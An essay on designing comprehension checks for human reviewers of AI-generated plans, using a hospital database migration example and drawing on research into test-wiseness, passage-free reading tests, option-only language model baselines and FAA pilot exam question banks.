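# How comprehension checks are passed without understanding, and how to design checks on reviewers of AI plans that resist it

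## What a comprehension check should show and how it can be passed without understanding

A comprehension check tests whether a person understands a plan before their approval of it counts. The plans come from AI systems that propose to act on an organization's behalf, such as by changing its software, running an experiment, or moving its records to another machine. The AI system that writes the plan is the planner, and the person who must approve it is the reviewer. A check might consist of five multiple-choice questions on a web page, a written explanation, or half an hour of questioning by a colleague.

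As with other tests, people can do well on a comprehension check without the knowledge it is meant to measure, and they have more reason to find out how when more depends on the result.

### Why an approval alone says little

An approval by itself records only that somebody pressed a button. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an AI system's output can still satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. He adds that a one-word approval may also follow real deliberation. The two approvals look the same afterwards.

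Some evidence suggests that reviewers now give each line of code less attention than they used to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted reviews and comments on proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed near 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes with traces of AI use, the comment rate was 36% of that baseline. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, but counting only reviews of the non-AI changes would have missed the drop in comments.

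Interviews also support this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, who work with agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). One shortcut they found was treating passed automated tests as a guarantee of correct code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must confirm one request after another stop looking closely at the requests. One small result concerns plans in particular. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory user study, found signs that having a language model refine its plan could raise people's trust without making them better at judging the plan.

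*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) states, "You cannot meaningfully override a plan you no longer understand." This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the claim hardly needs experimental support, because a reviewer who cannot tell when a plan has gone wrong has no basis for stopping it.

A comprehension check provides evidence that the reviewer understood the plan, which approval alone cannot provide, and it gives the reviewer a reason to read the plan before approving it. Passing the check does not certify the plan, because someone can understand a plan completely and still misjudge it.

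### What a reviewer who understands can do

Suppose a hospital's AI system plans to move the prescription records to a new database. For 48 hours, both databases receive every new prescription. At 02:00 on Sunday, the hospital switches to the new database. The old database stays read-only for 30 days as the fallback.

This plan doesn't protect prescriptions entered after the switch. They exist only in the new database, so if the hospital goes back to the old one on Wednesday, it loses everything doctors have prescribed since early Sunday. The potential loss grows every day that the hospital still relies on the fallback. On a quick reading the plan looks cautious because it includes an overlap, a switch at a quiet hour and a month in which the hospital can return to the old database.

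How much of this must a reviewer grasp? *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the adequacy of understanding depend on who is to understand, what, and for what purpose. A reviewer's purpose is to decide whether the plan should go ahead, so it makes sense to define understanding by what the reviewer can do with the plan:

- Say what the plan will do, in concrete cases. A prescription written at noon on Saturday goes into both databases; one written at noon on Monday goes only into the new one.
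- Predict what happens when conditions change. If the new database fails on Wednesday and staff return to the old one, Monday's prescription is missing. Nobody can type it back in, either, until someone lifts the read-only setting.
- Find what is wrong. The fallback protects prescriptions from before the switch and none from after it.

The people who run the check can use a seeded fault, an error they put into the plan on purpose, to test whether a reviewer can find what is wrong when the plan may well be sound.

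None of this requires the reviewer to be able to carry out the migration. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a software developer need not memorize syntax but must be able to reason about how the system fails and what must stay true while it runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also includes knowing which interventions are available and what they would probably lead to. At the hospital, the intervention is going back to the old database, and a hurried reviewer misses its consequences.

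A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group worked with an agent that edited their code directly, the other with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. The students then answered questions about which elements their code contained, which of two equivalent snippets was theirs, what a given snippet was for, and how the website would change if the snippet changed. Agent users had completed the game more accurately, yet they scored much lower on comprehension overall. They did not clearly do worse on the questions about changes, possibly because they could see the snippet and reason from it on the spot. A check made up only of such questions would probably have missed the difference between the groups.

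Self-rated confidence and reading time are easier to measure than comprehension, but they are poor substitutes for it. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists self-rated confidence among the ways researchers measure code comprehension, along with asking people to describe, edit or repair a program. Such ratings are harmless in a laboratory but close to useless once an approval depends on them. Reading time is not much better. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using the coding assistant Copilot, found that participants with lower comprehension spent nearly three times as much of their session viewing the assistant's responses.

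### Three ways to a false pass

A false pass is a pass by a reviewer who does not understand the plan. Reviewers can get one through clues in the questions, prepared answers, or outside help.

The easiest way to pass a check without understanding is to use clues in the questions. Test-wiseness is skill at using a test's format and wording to score well without the knowledge being tested, and a reviewer needs very little of it if the questions are carelessly written. The programmer Geoffrey Litt has an agent write a five-question quiz on each code change, following the public instructions in geoffreylitt's *Explain Diff*. On July 8, 2026, a user commented below the instructions that the correct answer was always the longest, so he could answer without reading the question. Another added that it tended to be the second option. Two comments are only anecdotal evidence, but people who build a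 check can measure the problem in their own questions with a no-plan baseline, which is the score that people or models reach when they answer without seeing the plan.

Rehearsal means preparing answers to expected questions and reproducing them without understanding. It works when questions are predictable, and questions about plans easily become predictable because whoever writes them will want to reuse what worked. A question template is a reusable form of question, such as "how is this step undone?", which the questioner fills in for each plan. The question pool is the full set of questions or templates that each check draws from. After a few checks, a reviewer at the hospital knows that the question about undoing a step will come, finds the word "fallback" in the plan, and answers that staff would return to the old database, which remains available for 30 days. The answer agrees with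 the plan, but the reviewer doesn't know that going back loses prescriptions. A questioner who accepts the answer has recorded a false pass on the point where the plan fails.

Reviewers can answer even good questions without understanding the plan. *quizzing-before-approving*, a published set of instructions for having an agent quiz a reviewer, uses a fixed rubric that includes restating the change, naming alternatives and describing how the change could fail. These are sensible things to ask, but someone who is asked them every week can prepare stock phrases for each. Held-back questions, of a kind reviewers have not seen, test whether their ordinary scores still reflect understanding. If ordinary scores have risen and scores on held-back questions have not, the likely explanation is score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure.

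Reviewers can also pass a check with outside help, from people or machines. Coaching is help from others that aims at passing the test rather than understanding the subject. A department that wants its plans approved by Friday might circulate last month's questions with model answers, or a colleague who took the check in the morning might brief those who take it after lunch. An AI system might supply answers during the check. Coaching often relies on clues and rehearsed answers, but it deserves separate treatment because the reviewer may not intend to cheat. People coached by their employer may believe they are only preparing.

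Reviewers should prepare, so a higher score after preparation is not by itself a sign of trouble. A reviewer who reads the hospital plan twice, draws the timeline and asks an engineer where a Monday prescription would be stored will score better than one who skims, and deserves to. Unlike rehearsal, honest preparation also helps a reviewer answer questions that nobody foresaw, such as what the pharmacy would see if the hospital went back for a single hour. A reviewer who has only learned the stock phrase about 30 days can't answer such a question. Help from colleagues can be judged the same way. Explaining where each prescription goes is teaching, while saying "they always ask about the fallback, so mention the 30 days" is coaching.

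Bodkin and colleagues count last-minute cramming as cheating, because the audits they propose test what people understood when they did the work. A check before approval only has to show that the reviewer understands the plan when approving it, so a reviewer who learned it the night before and really knows it should pass.

### Why stricter checks fail the wrong people

The opposite error is the false fail, where a reviewer understands the plan but fails the check. Bodkin and colleagues say an assessor should make allowance for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language of the questioning. Memory belongs on the list too. A hospital engineer who saw at once that going back loses prescriptions may still forget whether the old database stays for 20 days or 30.

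A numerical example shows the tradeoff between the two errors. Suppose a check has five multiple-choice questions with four options each. A reviewer who guesses blindly answers each question correctly with probability 0.25. Suppose also that clues in the wording raise this to 0.6 for a test-wise reviewer, and that a reviewer who understands the plan answers each question correctly with probability 0.9. If the answers are independent, the results are as follows.

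| Pass mark | Blind guesser passes | Test-wise reviewer passes | Reviewer who understands fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 10% | 68% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% | 34% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 8% | 41% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. A pass mark high enough to exclude test-wise reviewers also fails a large share of the people who should pass. Tight time limits and a ban on notes can have the same effect, because they make the check harder for slow or nervous reviewers as well as for those who don't understand the plan.

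The trade-off holds for a given set of questions, and better questions ease it. If the questions contain no clues, the test-wise reviewer has to guess, and a pass mark of four lets through 2% instead of 34%, without failing any more of the reviewers who understand the plan. More questions also help. With twenty questions of the original quality and a pass mark of sixteen, the test-wise reviewer passes about 5% of the time and the one who understands fails about 4% of the time, though the check takes four times as long. Which error is worse depends on the plan. For the hospital migration, a false fail causes a delay and some ill will, while a false pass could leave patients without their prescriptions. But if competent people keep failing, their organization will press for an easier check.

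### Who uses such checks, and what anyone knows about them

Programmers have started using comprehension checks. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) says he does not send code to others until he can pass a quiz on it, and he applies the same rule when he reviews their code. Some reviewers apply a rougher version to other people. Respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey on reviewing AI-written code, described measures such as rejecting a change until a human explains or implements it.

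The idea is still mostly at the proposal stage among researchers. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. They know of no published assurance regime for the most advanced AI systems that requires people to demonstrate understanding before work can continue. Nobody has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a first pilot found no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't work. Lumbroso proposes a related test of whether a second reader can use the record of a decision to predict what an agent will do when conditions change, but this test scores the record rather than the reviewer.

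As of October 2026, no published study appears to follow a comprehension check on reviewers of AI plans over time, with approvals depending on the result. The nearest work comes from classrooms and single laboratory sessions. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) followed student teams for a few weeks, through the last lectures of a software project course, but no approval depended on their understanding. Students who relied most on AI understood very little of their code in lectures 9 and 10, but by lectures 11 and 12 comprehension was improving at every level of AI use. Balepur and colleagues ran one session per student, did not tell students beforehand that they would be asked about their code, and left repeated quizzes over successive projects to future work.

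These designs are suited to testing whether AI assistance harms understanding. They cannot show how a check becomes less reliable over time, because no participant had a reason or an opportunity to prepare for the questions. Litt's quiz has the same limitation as evidence, because he sets it for himself and a false pass would fool only him. People come under pressure to pass without understanding when someone else requires the pass, the questions recur, and an employer is waiting for the approval.

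Other tested occupations have faced those conditions for decades, so most of the usable evidence comes from pilot licensing, schooling, auditing and similar fields. Bodkin and colleagues look to the examination standards for nuclear operators and pilots as models. But a pilot's examination covers a fairly stable body of knowledge, whereas every AI plan is new, so memorized facts should help a reviewer less, though memorized forms of answer may help just as much. Pilots and nuclear operators also work with engineered systems whose principles are well understood, a difference that Bodkin and colleagues stress. Findings on how people come to pass without understanding probably carry over to reviewers of AI plans, because they depend on incentives and repeated questions, but the size of an effect measured among student pilots or schoolchildren is a much weaker guide.

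## Finding out how many questions can be answered without the plan

People who have never seen a plan can often answer questions about it correctly. The higher their average score on four-option questions is above the 25% expected from blind guessing, the weaker the evidence that a reviewer who passes knows the plan.

The best-known account of how test-takers score above chance by guessing well is *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* by Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965). Tsuchihira (2008) quotes their definition of test-wiseness in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores*, and it covers using the testing situation as well as the test's format. *What is test wiseness?*, a summary by the test developer ITB Academic Tests, divides their framework into general strategies and strategies that depend on the test's purpose and its author's likely intentions. The general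 strategies include pacing oneself, avoiding slips, and guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized. These mostly stop people from losing points they deserve, so they do little harm in a comprehension check, while clues in the questions do more.

### Clues in the wording

The examples below are invented questions about the hospital plan, which has a 48-hour overlap, a switch at 02:00 on Sunday and a 30-day read-only fallback.

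- The correct option is the longest. "Why does the old database stay available? (a) To save money. (b) To train new staff. (c) So that staff can return to it within 30 days if the new database fails. (d) To speed up searches." Writers add detail to make the right answer indisputable and take less trouble over the wrong ones.
- Only one option fits the grammar. "During the 48 hours, each new prescription produces an (a) duplicate form, (b) entry in both databases, (c) message to the doctor, (d) printed label." Only (b) can follow "an".
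- The correct option repeats a word from the question. "What is the fallback for? (a) Comparing prices. (b) Training staff. (c) Falling back if the new database fails. (d) Storing X-rays."
- The wrong options contain absolute terms. "Which statement about the switch is true? (a) It never affects patients. (b) All staff must attend. (c) It may leave some prescriptions in only one database. (d) It always takes an hour." Bethel University's *Test Wiseness*, a handout for students, teaches that words such as "all", "never" and "only" usually make a statement false.
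- The wrong options overlap. "Why does the hospital switch at 02:00 on Sunday? (a) Night work is cheaper. (b) The work costs less at that hour. (c) Few doctors are prescribing then. (d) Engineers charge less at night." Three options make the same claim, and since only one option can be right, the test-taker can strike out all three.
- One question gives away another. Question 2 asks when the old database becomes read-only. Question 6 begins, "After the old database becomes read-only at 02:00 on Sunday, where do new prescriptions go?"

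Citizendium's *Test-wiseness* lists all of these and adds spelling mistakes, which tend to appear in the wrong options because writers mainly check the right one.

Questions that give away the answers to other questions are a bigger problem in a comprehension check than in most school exams. An exam on a year's history lessons covers many topics, so most of its questions have little to do with each other. Ten questions about one migration will almost inevitably mention dates, systems and steps that help a reviewer answer other questions in the set.

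### How much people gain from the clues

Researchers have built tests in which every question contains such a clue. B. G. Gibb's 1964 Stanford dissertation includes one with 70 questions. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two tests of 24 questions each, with four questions for each of six types of clue, including option length, similar options and giveaways. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one test and 65.7% on the other. These averages come from able students on tests where every question had a clue, so they are probably too high for an ordinary test.

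Ordinary tests do contain clues, though, and the people who write them may not notice. Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected seventh-grade students' comments on a test made of faulty questions. The students seemed quite good at using the clues, while teachers' comments suggested that the teachers didn't know they were supplying any. Professional test writers leave clues too. Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, gave a practice version of the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, to 390 Chinese candidates. Yang counted a question as open to test-wiseness only if two judges agreed that it was and the candidates' answers supported their judgment. Between 48% and 64% of the listening and reading questions met this standard.

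Yang also interviewed 40 of the candidates while they worked through selected questions. The test-wise candidates did better by combining clues with partial knowledge. Reviewers could do the same, because they usually know something about the kind of system a plan would change, even when they have only skimmed the plan. A clue that eliminates two options may be enough for such a reviewer to answer correctly.

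Some studies measure how strongly test-wiseness is related to test scores. Tsuchihira found a correlation of 0.38 with English listening scores among 67 Japanese university students, but the test-wiseness test was unreliable, and students with better English may have found both tests easier. ITB Academic Tests attributes up to 16% of the variance in students' multiple-choice scores to clues. These figures only measure differences between test-takers. If clues raised everyone's score by the same amount, the correlation would be zero and the check would still be too easy to pass, so a builder needs to know what people score without the plan.

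For a master's thesis at Mississippi State University, *Test-wiseness and background knowledge*, Roberson (2020) had participants answer questions from an introductory psychology question bank without studying for them. They averaged 40.75% on questions with four options, where guessing would average 25%. When each question was shown with only one possible answer, they averaged 42.2%, and Roberson gives the chance level there as 25% too. Participants who said they had learned the material before were not significantly more accurate than those who said they had guessed. Everyday knowledge of psychology probably accounts for some of the margin over chance, and Roberson does not attribute all of it to clues in the questions.

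### Reading tests without the passage

A reading test with the passages removed is the closest thing in schooling to giving reviewers the questions without the plan. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave undergraduates the reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The undergraduates scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Questions that were hard with the passages also tended to be hard without them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the SAT reading task substantially measures things unrelated to reading comprehension. A later study of the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, used two parallel forms with and without passages. Scores without passages were again much better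 than chance, and an analysis of the individual questions classed more than 60% of them as flawed.

Freedle and Kostin objected in 1994 that Katz's group had exaggerated. They tried to predict each reading question's difficulty from 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply from Katz's group, passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variance in difficulty and question features for little. Both sides could be right about their data, because a dense passage can make a question harder for people who read it even when people who never saw the passage can still answer the question.

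The test maker, Educational Testing Service, studied how people answered reading questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave the questions alone to verbally able students in eight secondary schools and asked them to describe their strategies. The students most often chose answers consistent with the other questions, or reconstructed the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. These strategies succeeded more often than ones less related to reading. Powers (1995) later called the exercise "an unconventional verbal reasoning task" in the title of a report. On this view, a high score without the passages may partly reflect real reading skill.

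That is a reasonable defence of the SAT, because a college wants to know how well an applicant reads in general, but it doesn't work for a comprehension check. A reviewer who can reconstruct a database migration from ten questions about it has real ability, but the hospital needs to know whether the reviewer understands this particular migration. Someone reconstructing a plan will tend to arrive at the usual version, which keeps the fallback up to date. The hospital's plan doesn't, which is the fact a reviewer most needs to notice.

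### Language models that see only the options

Language models can take a test many times without the plan at little cost. Most published studies make the task harder by also hiding the question, so the models see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way on three sets of questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions.

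The same researchers examined 180 of the explanations that models gave for their choices. Some relied on superficial clues, as when one model said it chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the question and then answered it. When models guessed at a science question, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. A high score from the options alone can therefore come from knowledge and inference as well as from careless wording.

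Models can also learn the habits of question writers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), researchers trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It picked the right answer 83% of the time on a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%. A reviewer who takes many checks by the same author could also learn that author's habits, though from far fewer examples.

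The most detailed results come from a bank of 11,990 questions for candidates for Ukrainian judgeships. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, only the answer options, and it scored 38.3%. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 27.8%, and searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording did worse than guessing. Ovcharov's explanation is that the correct options read like real law and many of the wrong ones do not.

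Ovcharov then tried to clean the bank by showing Haiku only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removing every question it got right five or more times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5% on them, also without seeing the questions. Screening with a weak model may therefore leave in questions that a stronger model could answer from the options alone.

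A score above chance can also come from favoring one answer position. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the cleaned questions only because it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. Shuffling the options, or subtracting the score that this habit alone would produce, removes the error.

### From single questions to false passes

Suppose a check has ten four-option questions and a pass mark of seven. If a reviewer without the plan answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and the answers are independent, the chance of a false pass is

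$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The sum adds the chances of getting exactly seven, eight, nine or ten questions right. With a 40% chance of getting each question right, these are about 4.2%, 1.1%, 0.2% and 0.01%, which total 5.5%.

| Correct per question without the plan | Roughly comparable case | Chance of a false pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Blind guessing | 0.35% |
| 40% | Roberson's participants with four options | 5.5% |
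| 50% | GPT-5.6 on Ovcharov's cleaned questions | 17% |
| 60% | The test-wise reviewer imagined earlier | 38% |

A reviewer who never opened a plan but had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly would still pass about one check in eighteen. That is about sixteen times as often as a reviewer with a 25% chance per question.

The average baseline can understate how many reviewers would pass without the plan. Suppose half of the reviewers would score 20% without it and the other half 60%. The average is 40%, for which the table gives a pass rate of 5.5%, but about 19% of these reviewers would pass, nearly all from the higher-scoring half. The spread of scores therefore matters as well as the average, and the highest scores in the panel deserve the closest look.

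Leaks may also be concentrated in a few questions. In Ovcharov's bank, Haiku answered 11.8% of the questions correctly in all eight orders, which almost never happens by luck. If a guesser always gets four of a check's ten questions right and the other six are sound, the guesser needs only three of those six and passes about 17% of the time. Replacing the four with sound questions brings the figure back to 0.35%.

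### Running the baseline

The best panel is a group of colleagues who do the same kind of work as the reviewers but have not seen the plan. Laypeople would miss answers that an engineer can work out from partial knowledge. The panel should try to score as high as possible, as reviewers will. They should receive all ten questions together, because giveaways and reconstruction only work when people can compare questions. Nobody on the panel should take the same check later.

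Five people are enough to show that some of a check's questions can be answered without the plan. They give 50 answers, of which guessing would get 12 or 13 right, and the chance of getting 20 or more right by luck is only about 1.4%. Identifying those questions takes more people. With a panel of twenty, a sensible rule is to reject any question that ten or more answer correctly. If people can only guess the answer to a question, it will be rejected about 1.4% of the time, while a question that people get right 60% of the time will be rejected about 87% of the time. With only eight people and a threshold of five, that second question would be rejected just 59% of the time.

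Few hospitals can spare twenty engineers for each plan. It would be more practical to have a large panel occasionally test the question templates on a few plans, and to use language models to test each new check. This takes a small change to Ovcharov's procedure, so that the model sees the question as well as the options, but not the plan. The model answers each question eight times with the options shuffled, and a question is rejected if five or more of the answers are correct. Random guessing would produce that result about 2.7% of the time. The model should also be given the whole set of questions at once, for the same reason as with people. Each run needs a fresh session without access to the organization's files, so that the model can't open the plan.

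Ovcharov advises using models from several vendors, and it makes sense to include the strongest one available. Eight answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from eight people, because the model has the same knowledge every time. A strong model may also know far more than any reviewer. Ovcharov had no human baseline, so nobody knows how many lawyers could match the 51.5%. If a model answers a question that twenty engineers could not, the question deserves another look but may be worth keeping.

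A score far below 25% on one question is often a good sign. If most engineers assume that the fallback contains Monday's prescriptions, they will get a question about it wrong without the plan, and the check will identify reviewers who share that assumption. But if every question has a surprising answer, reviewers can learn to choose whatever looks least likely.

### Telling clues from expertise

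A question with no clues in its wording can still be useless if people can answer it from general expertise. For example, anyone who works in a hospital can say why it would change databases at 02:00 on a Sunday. Better wording can remove a clue, but it can't fix this problem, so the author has to ask about something else.

One way to tell whether engineers are using expertise or clues in the options is to ask them the question without the options or the plan. Engineers who can still write the correct answer are using expertise, while those who find it only when they see the options are getting help from them. A further test is to show only the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) makes this test more precise by asking models to choose an answer from the options and then guess the missing question. It flags the item only if the answer is right and the guessed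 question is wrong, since a model that works out the real question has done more than follow a superficial clue.

Test-takers can also report how they answered. In *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, test-takers said after each question whether they had known the answer, used partial knowledge, followed a cue in the test or chosen at random. Collecting these reports takes little effort, but they may be unreliable. In Roberson's study, participants who said they had learned the material did no better than those who said they had guessed.

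Repaired questions need testing too, because repairs can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* found that some of the wrong options language models had written to make one benchmark harder were implausible, and others were actually correct. When Ovcharov replaced wrong options with true legal statements from other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, scored 16.8% from the options alone, down from 38.6%. The lower score is no better as a baseline, because a test-taker who notices the pattern can reverse it to score higher.

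### Rewriting a question about the hospital plan

Here is a bad question about the most important weakness in the plan:

"What happens to new prescriptions if the hospital goes back to the old database? (a) Nothing ever happens to them. (b) The pharmacy always prints them. (c) Those entered after the switch will be missing, because they went only into the new database. (d) All of them go to the doctors by email."

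The right answer, (c), is the longest, and each wrong answer contains an absolute or near-absolute term. Shortening (c) and cutting "ever", "always" and "all" would remove those clues. But two of the wrong options would still be silly, and an engineer could still guess (c) from experience with other migrations.

A better version asks for a result that depends on the details of this plan:

"The new database fails at noon on Wednesday, and staff return to the old one. Which of these prescriptions is the most recent one they will find there? (a) One written at noon on Thursday of the previous week. (b) One written at noon on Saturday. (c) One written at noon on Monday. (d) One written at 11:00 on Wednesday."

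The answer is (b), because Saturday's prescription went into both databases and Monday's went only into the new one. Each wrong option matches a possible misreading. Someone who chooses (a) may think the old database stopped receiving prescriptions when the 48 hours began. Option (c) would be right if the 48 hours came after the switch, and (d) if the hospital kept the old database up to date. All of these are sensible ways to run a migration, so an engineer who hasn't seen the plan has little reason to pick one over another.

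The first option is still slightly longer than the others, and some people will avoid the earliest and latest dates out of habit, so the author should test the new version on people who don't have the plan, too. The new version also mentions that staff can return to the old database, so it can't appear in the same check as a question asking what the fallback is.

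## Keeping the questions from being learned in advance

A question that nobody can answer without the plan may still become easy once reviewers know it is coming. They may have seen it in an earlier check or heard about it from a colleague. In one well-documented case, US student pilots could read every question on their licensing exam in advance for nearly two decades.

### A public bank of 915 questions

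Private pilots in the US must pass a multiple-choice test from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to be certified. In the early 2000s each test had 60 questions from a bank of 915, and the FAA had made its banks public since the mid-1980s. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004) describes how a student could exploit this. The crudest method was a flash card with the question's number on the front and the letter of the right answer on the back, so the student didn't have to read the question. Students could also use mnemonics. For example, the answer to a flight-planning problem involving Addison airport had traditionally been A. The answer to a problem about a flight to Redbird airport was 8 minutes, which a student could remember by picturing a red bird flying a figure eight. Such tricks saved the most effort on problems that otherwise required long calculations.

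The FAA's computers recorded how long candidates took. The private pilot test took 73 minutes on average, but the fastest candidate finished in two minutes, or two seconds per question. The fastest time was also two minutes for the instrument rating (average 79) and eleven minutes for the commercial certificate (average 91). One question was how long an airplane could circle over one airport before leaving for another, given the fuel on board, the wind and the rate of fuel consumption. Candidates took 569 seconds on average to answer it, and the fastest took six.

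These times strongly suggest that some candidates knew the answers in advance, although Casner and colleagues don't give the scores of the fastest ones, some of whom may have just clicked through. Even a fast candidate with a perfect score might understand flying, because, as Casner and colleagues point out, a student could learn the subject properly and then memorize the answers to get the test over with. They ran an experiment to find out whether that was happening.

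### What happened when researchers changed the questions

Forty-eight student pilots took one of two extra tests, most of them right after the official test and some up to three days later. The tests mixed unaltered FAA questions with changed ones. If the pilots understood the material, they should have done about equally well on both kinds of question.

| Change to the FAA question | Mean score, unaltered | Mean score, changed |
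| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer options in a different order | 87.5% or similar | No difference |
| Light rewording of question and answers | 87.5% or similar | No difference |
| Same calculation or chart-reading task with new data | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| New question about the same concept | 87.5% | 64.6% |

The questions about wing flaps illustrate the last row. The bank contained two, and the right answer to both was that flaps allow a steeper descent without increasing airspeed. The researchers' new question also asked about the purpose of flaps, but its right answer was that they permit safe flight at slower speeds during approach and landing. A student who understood flaps could answer all three.

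The pilots apparently weren't relying on answer letters or exact wording, at least for questions about facts and concepts. Casner and colleagues didn't shuffle the options on calculation problems, where a trick like "A for Addison" would have helped most. The 14-point drop with new data is harder to explain away, because the solution method stayed the same. Some of these students could evidently handle the airports in the FAA's questions better than other airports.

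The drop of 23 points on new questions is larger but less certain. Casner and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have been harder than the FAA's, or different in content. Three flight instructors had judged them no harder, but the study did not check this by giving both kinds of question to students who had never seen the bank. If those students had also scored 23 points lower on the new questions, difficulty would explain the whole drop. Some pilots may also have been unwilling to work through unfamiliar questions when nothing depended on the result.

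Even 64.6% is far above the 33% that guessing would give with three options, so these pilots had learned a good deal about flying. The published question bank probably made them seem to know more than they did. The same is likely to happen with reviewers. Nearly all will understand something about a plan, so rehearsal will mostly help people with partial understanding pass.

In *No Easy Answers*, an article Casner wrote for AOPA, a US pilots' association, the flight instructor Steve Philipson defended memorizing, arguing that anyone who memorizes a thousand FAA questions has shown enough familiarity with the material. He is right about some facts. For example, a certain class of airspace extends by default to 2,500 feet above the ground. No principle explains that number, so a student who has memorized it has learned all there is to learn. Casner and colleagues suggest that the question bank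 should cover such facts exhaustively. But memorizing isn't enough for flight planning, because pilots will need to plan flights that no exam has mentioned. A reviewer's work is closer to flight planning. The 30 days in the hospital plan are a plain fact, but the reviewer has to work out that Monday's prescriptions would be lost.

### Unpublished questions leak too

In July 2003 the FAA began shuffling the answer options and stopped linking its question numbers to the published questions. It also released only a few examples of each type of calculation problem, so candidates would face the same type of problem with different data. Soon afterwards it stopped publishing the live questions.

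Companies kept selling study guides after the FAA's test questions were no longer public. *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks* (Wood, 2011) reported a flight instructors' association's complaint that far more candidates were failing after the FAA revised several question banks without notice. The questions had been out of public view for nearly seven years by then, but the association's director said that study guides contained "historically accurate representations of test questions". Some university flight programs noticed that their students' practice test results no longer matched their results on the real test.

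This is weak evidence that candidates had been preparing for particular questions. The association gave no failure rates, its members had a stake in the matter, and harder questions would have produced the same complaint. One candidate commented below the article that he had read the material rather than memorizing answers, and had still passed with only 72.

The instructors and the pilots' association asked the FAA to bring back the old questions, let the failed candidates retake the test, and erase the failures from their records. An organization that suddenly changes its comprehension check should expect similar requests, some of them from people who did understand the plans.

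The FAA now keeps the questions secret but gives notice of changes in the subject matter. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that candidates can take sample tests, while the agency continuously adds and revises live questions, partly to protect the test's security. The FAA's *June 2026 Edition* (2026) notice to the training community mentions a quarterly cycle for such changes. The FAA's *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (2026), from August, announces that the airline pilot test will drop questions about one turboprop airliner on October 26. Candidates could previously study charts and diagrams in a printed supplement, but according to the same advisory, the FAA is building the images into the questions and won't let anyone preview them. Also from October 26, the tests for small drones and for instrument flying in airplanes will include chart images that are not in the supplement.

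A candidate can therefore know that there will be a chart question but not which chart it will use. This resembles the switch to new data that lowered participants' scores by 14 points in the NASA study. The questions may not stay secret, however. Dauntless Aviation, a test-preparation company, advertises "actual, current, and realistic FAA test questions". The advertisement is weak evidence that the company has the real questions, but candidates evidently still want to buy them.

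### How much a person can memorize in a day

The European Aviation Safety Agency had the opposite problem a few years later. European pilot exams used a confidential question bank, and the agency's rulemaking procedure seemed to require publishing it. The agency commissioned a study, *Impact assessment of the publication of questions of theoretical examinations* (Moebus, Moebus and colleagues, 2009), to find out whether candidates could pass by memorizing if the bank were published.

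Twenty university students who knew nothing about aviation were given 136 meteorology questions with the answers. They had to read each question at least five times, which took about three and a half hours, based on the average reading time. The next day they took a test on the same questions and a reworded version of each. The pass mark was 75%. They averaged 86.6% on the original questions and 3.67 points lower on the reworded ones.

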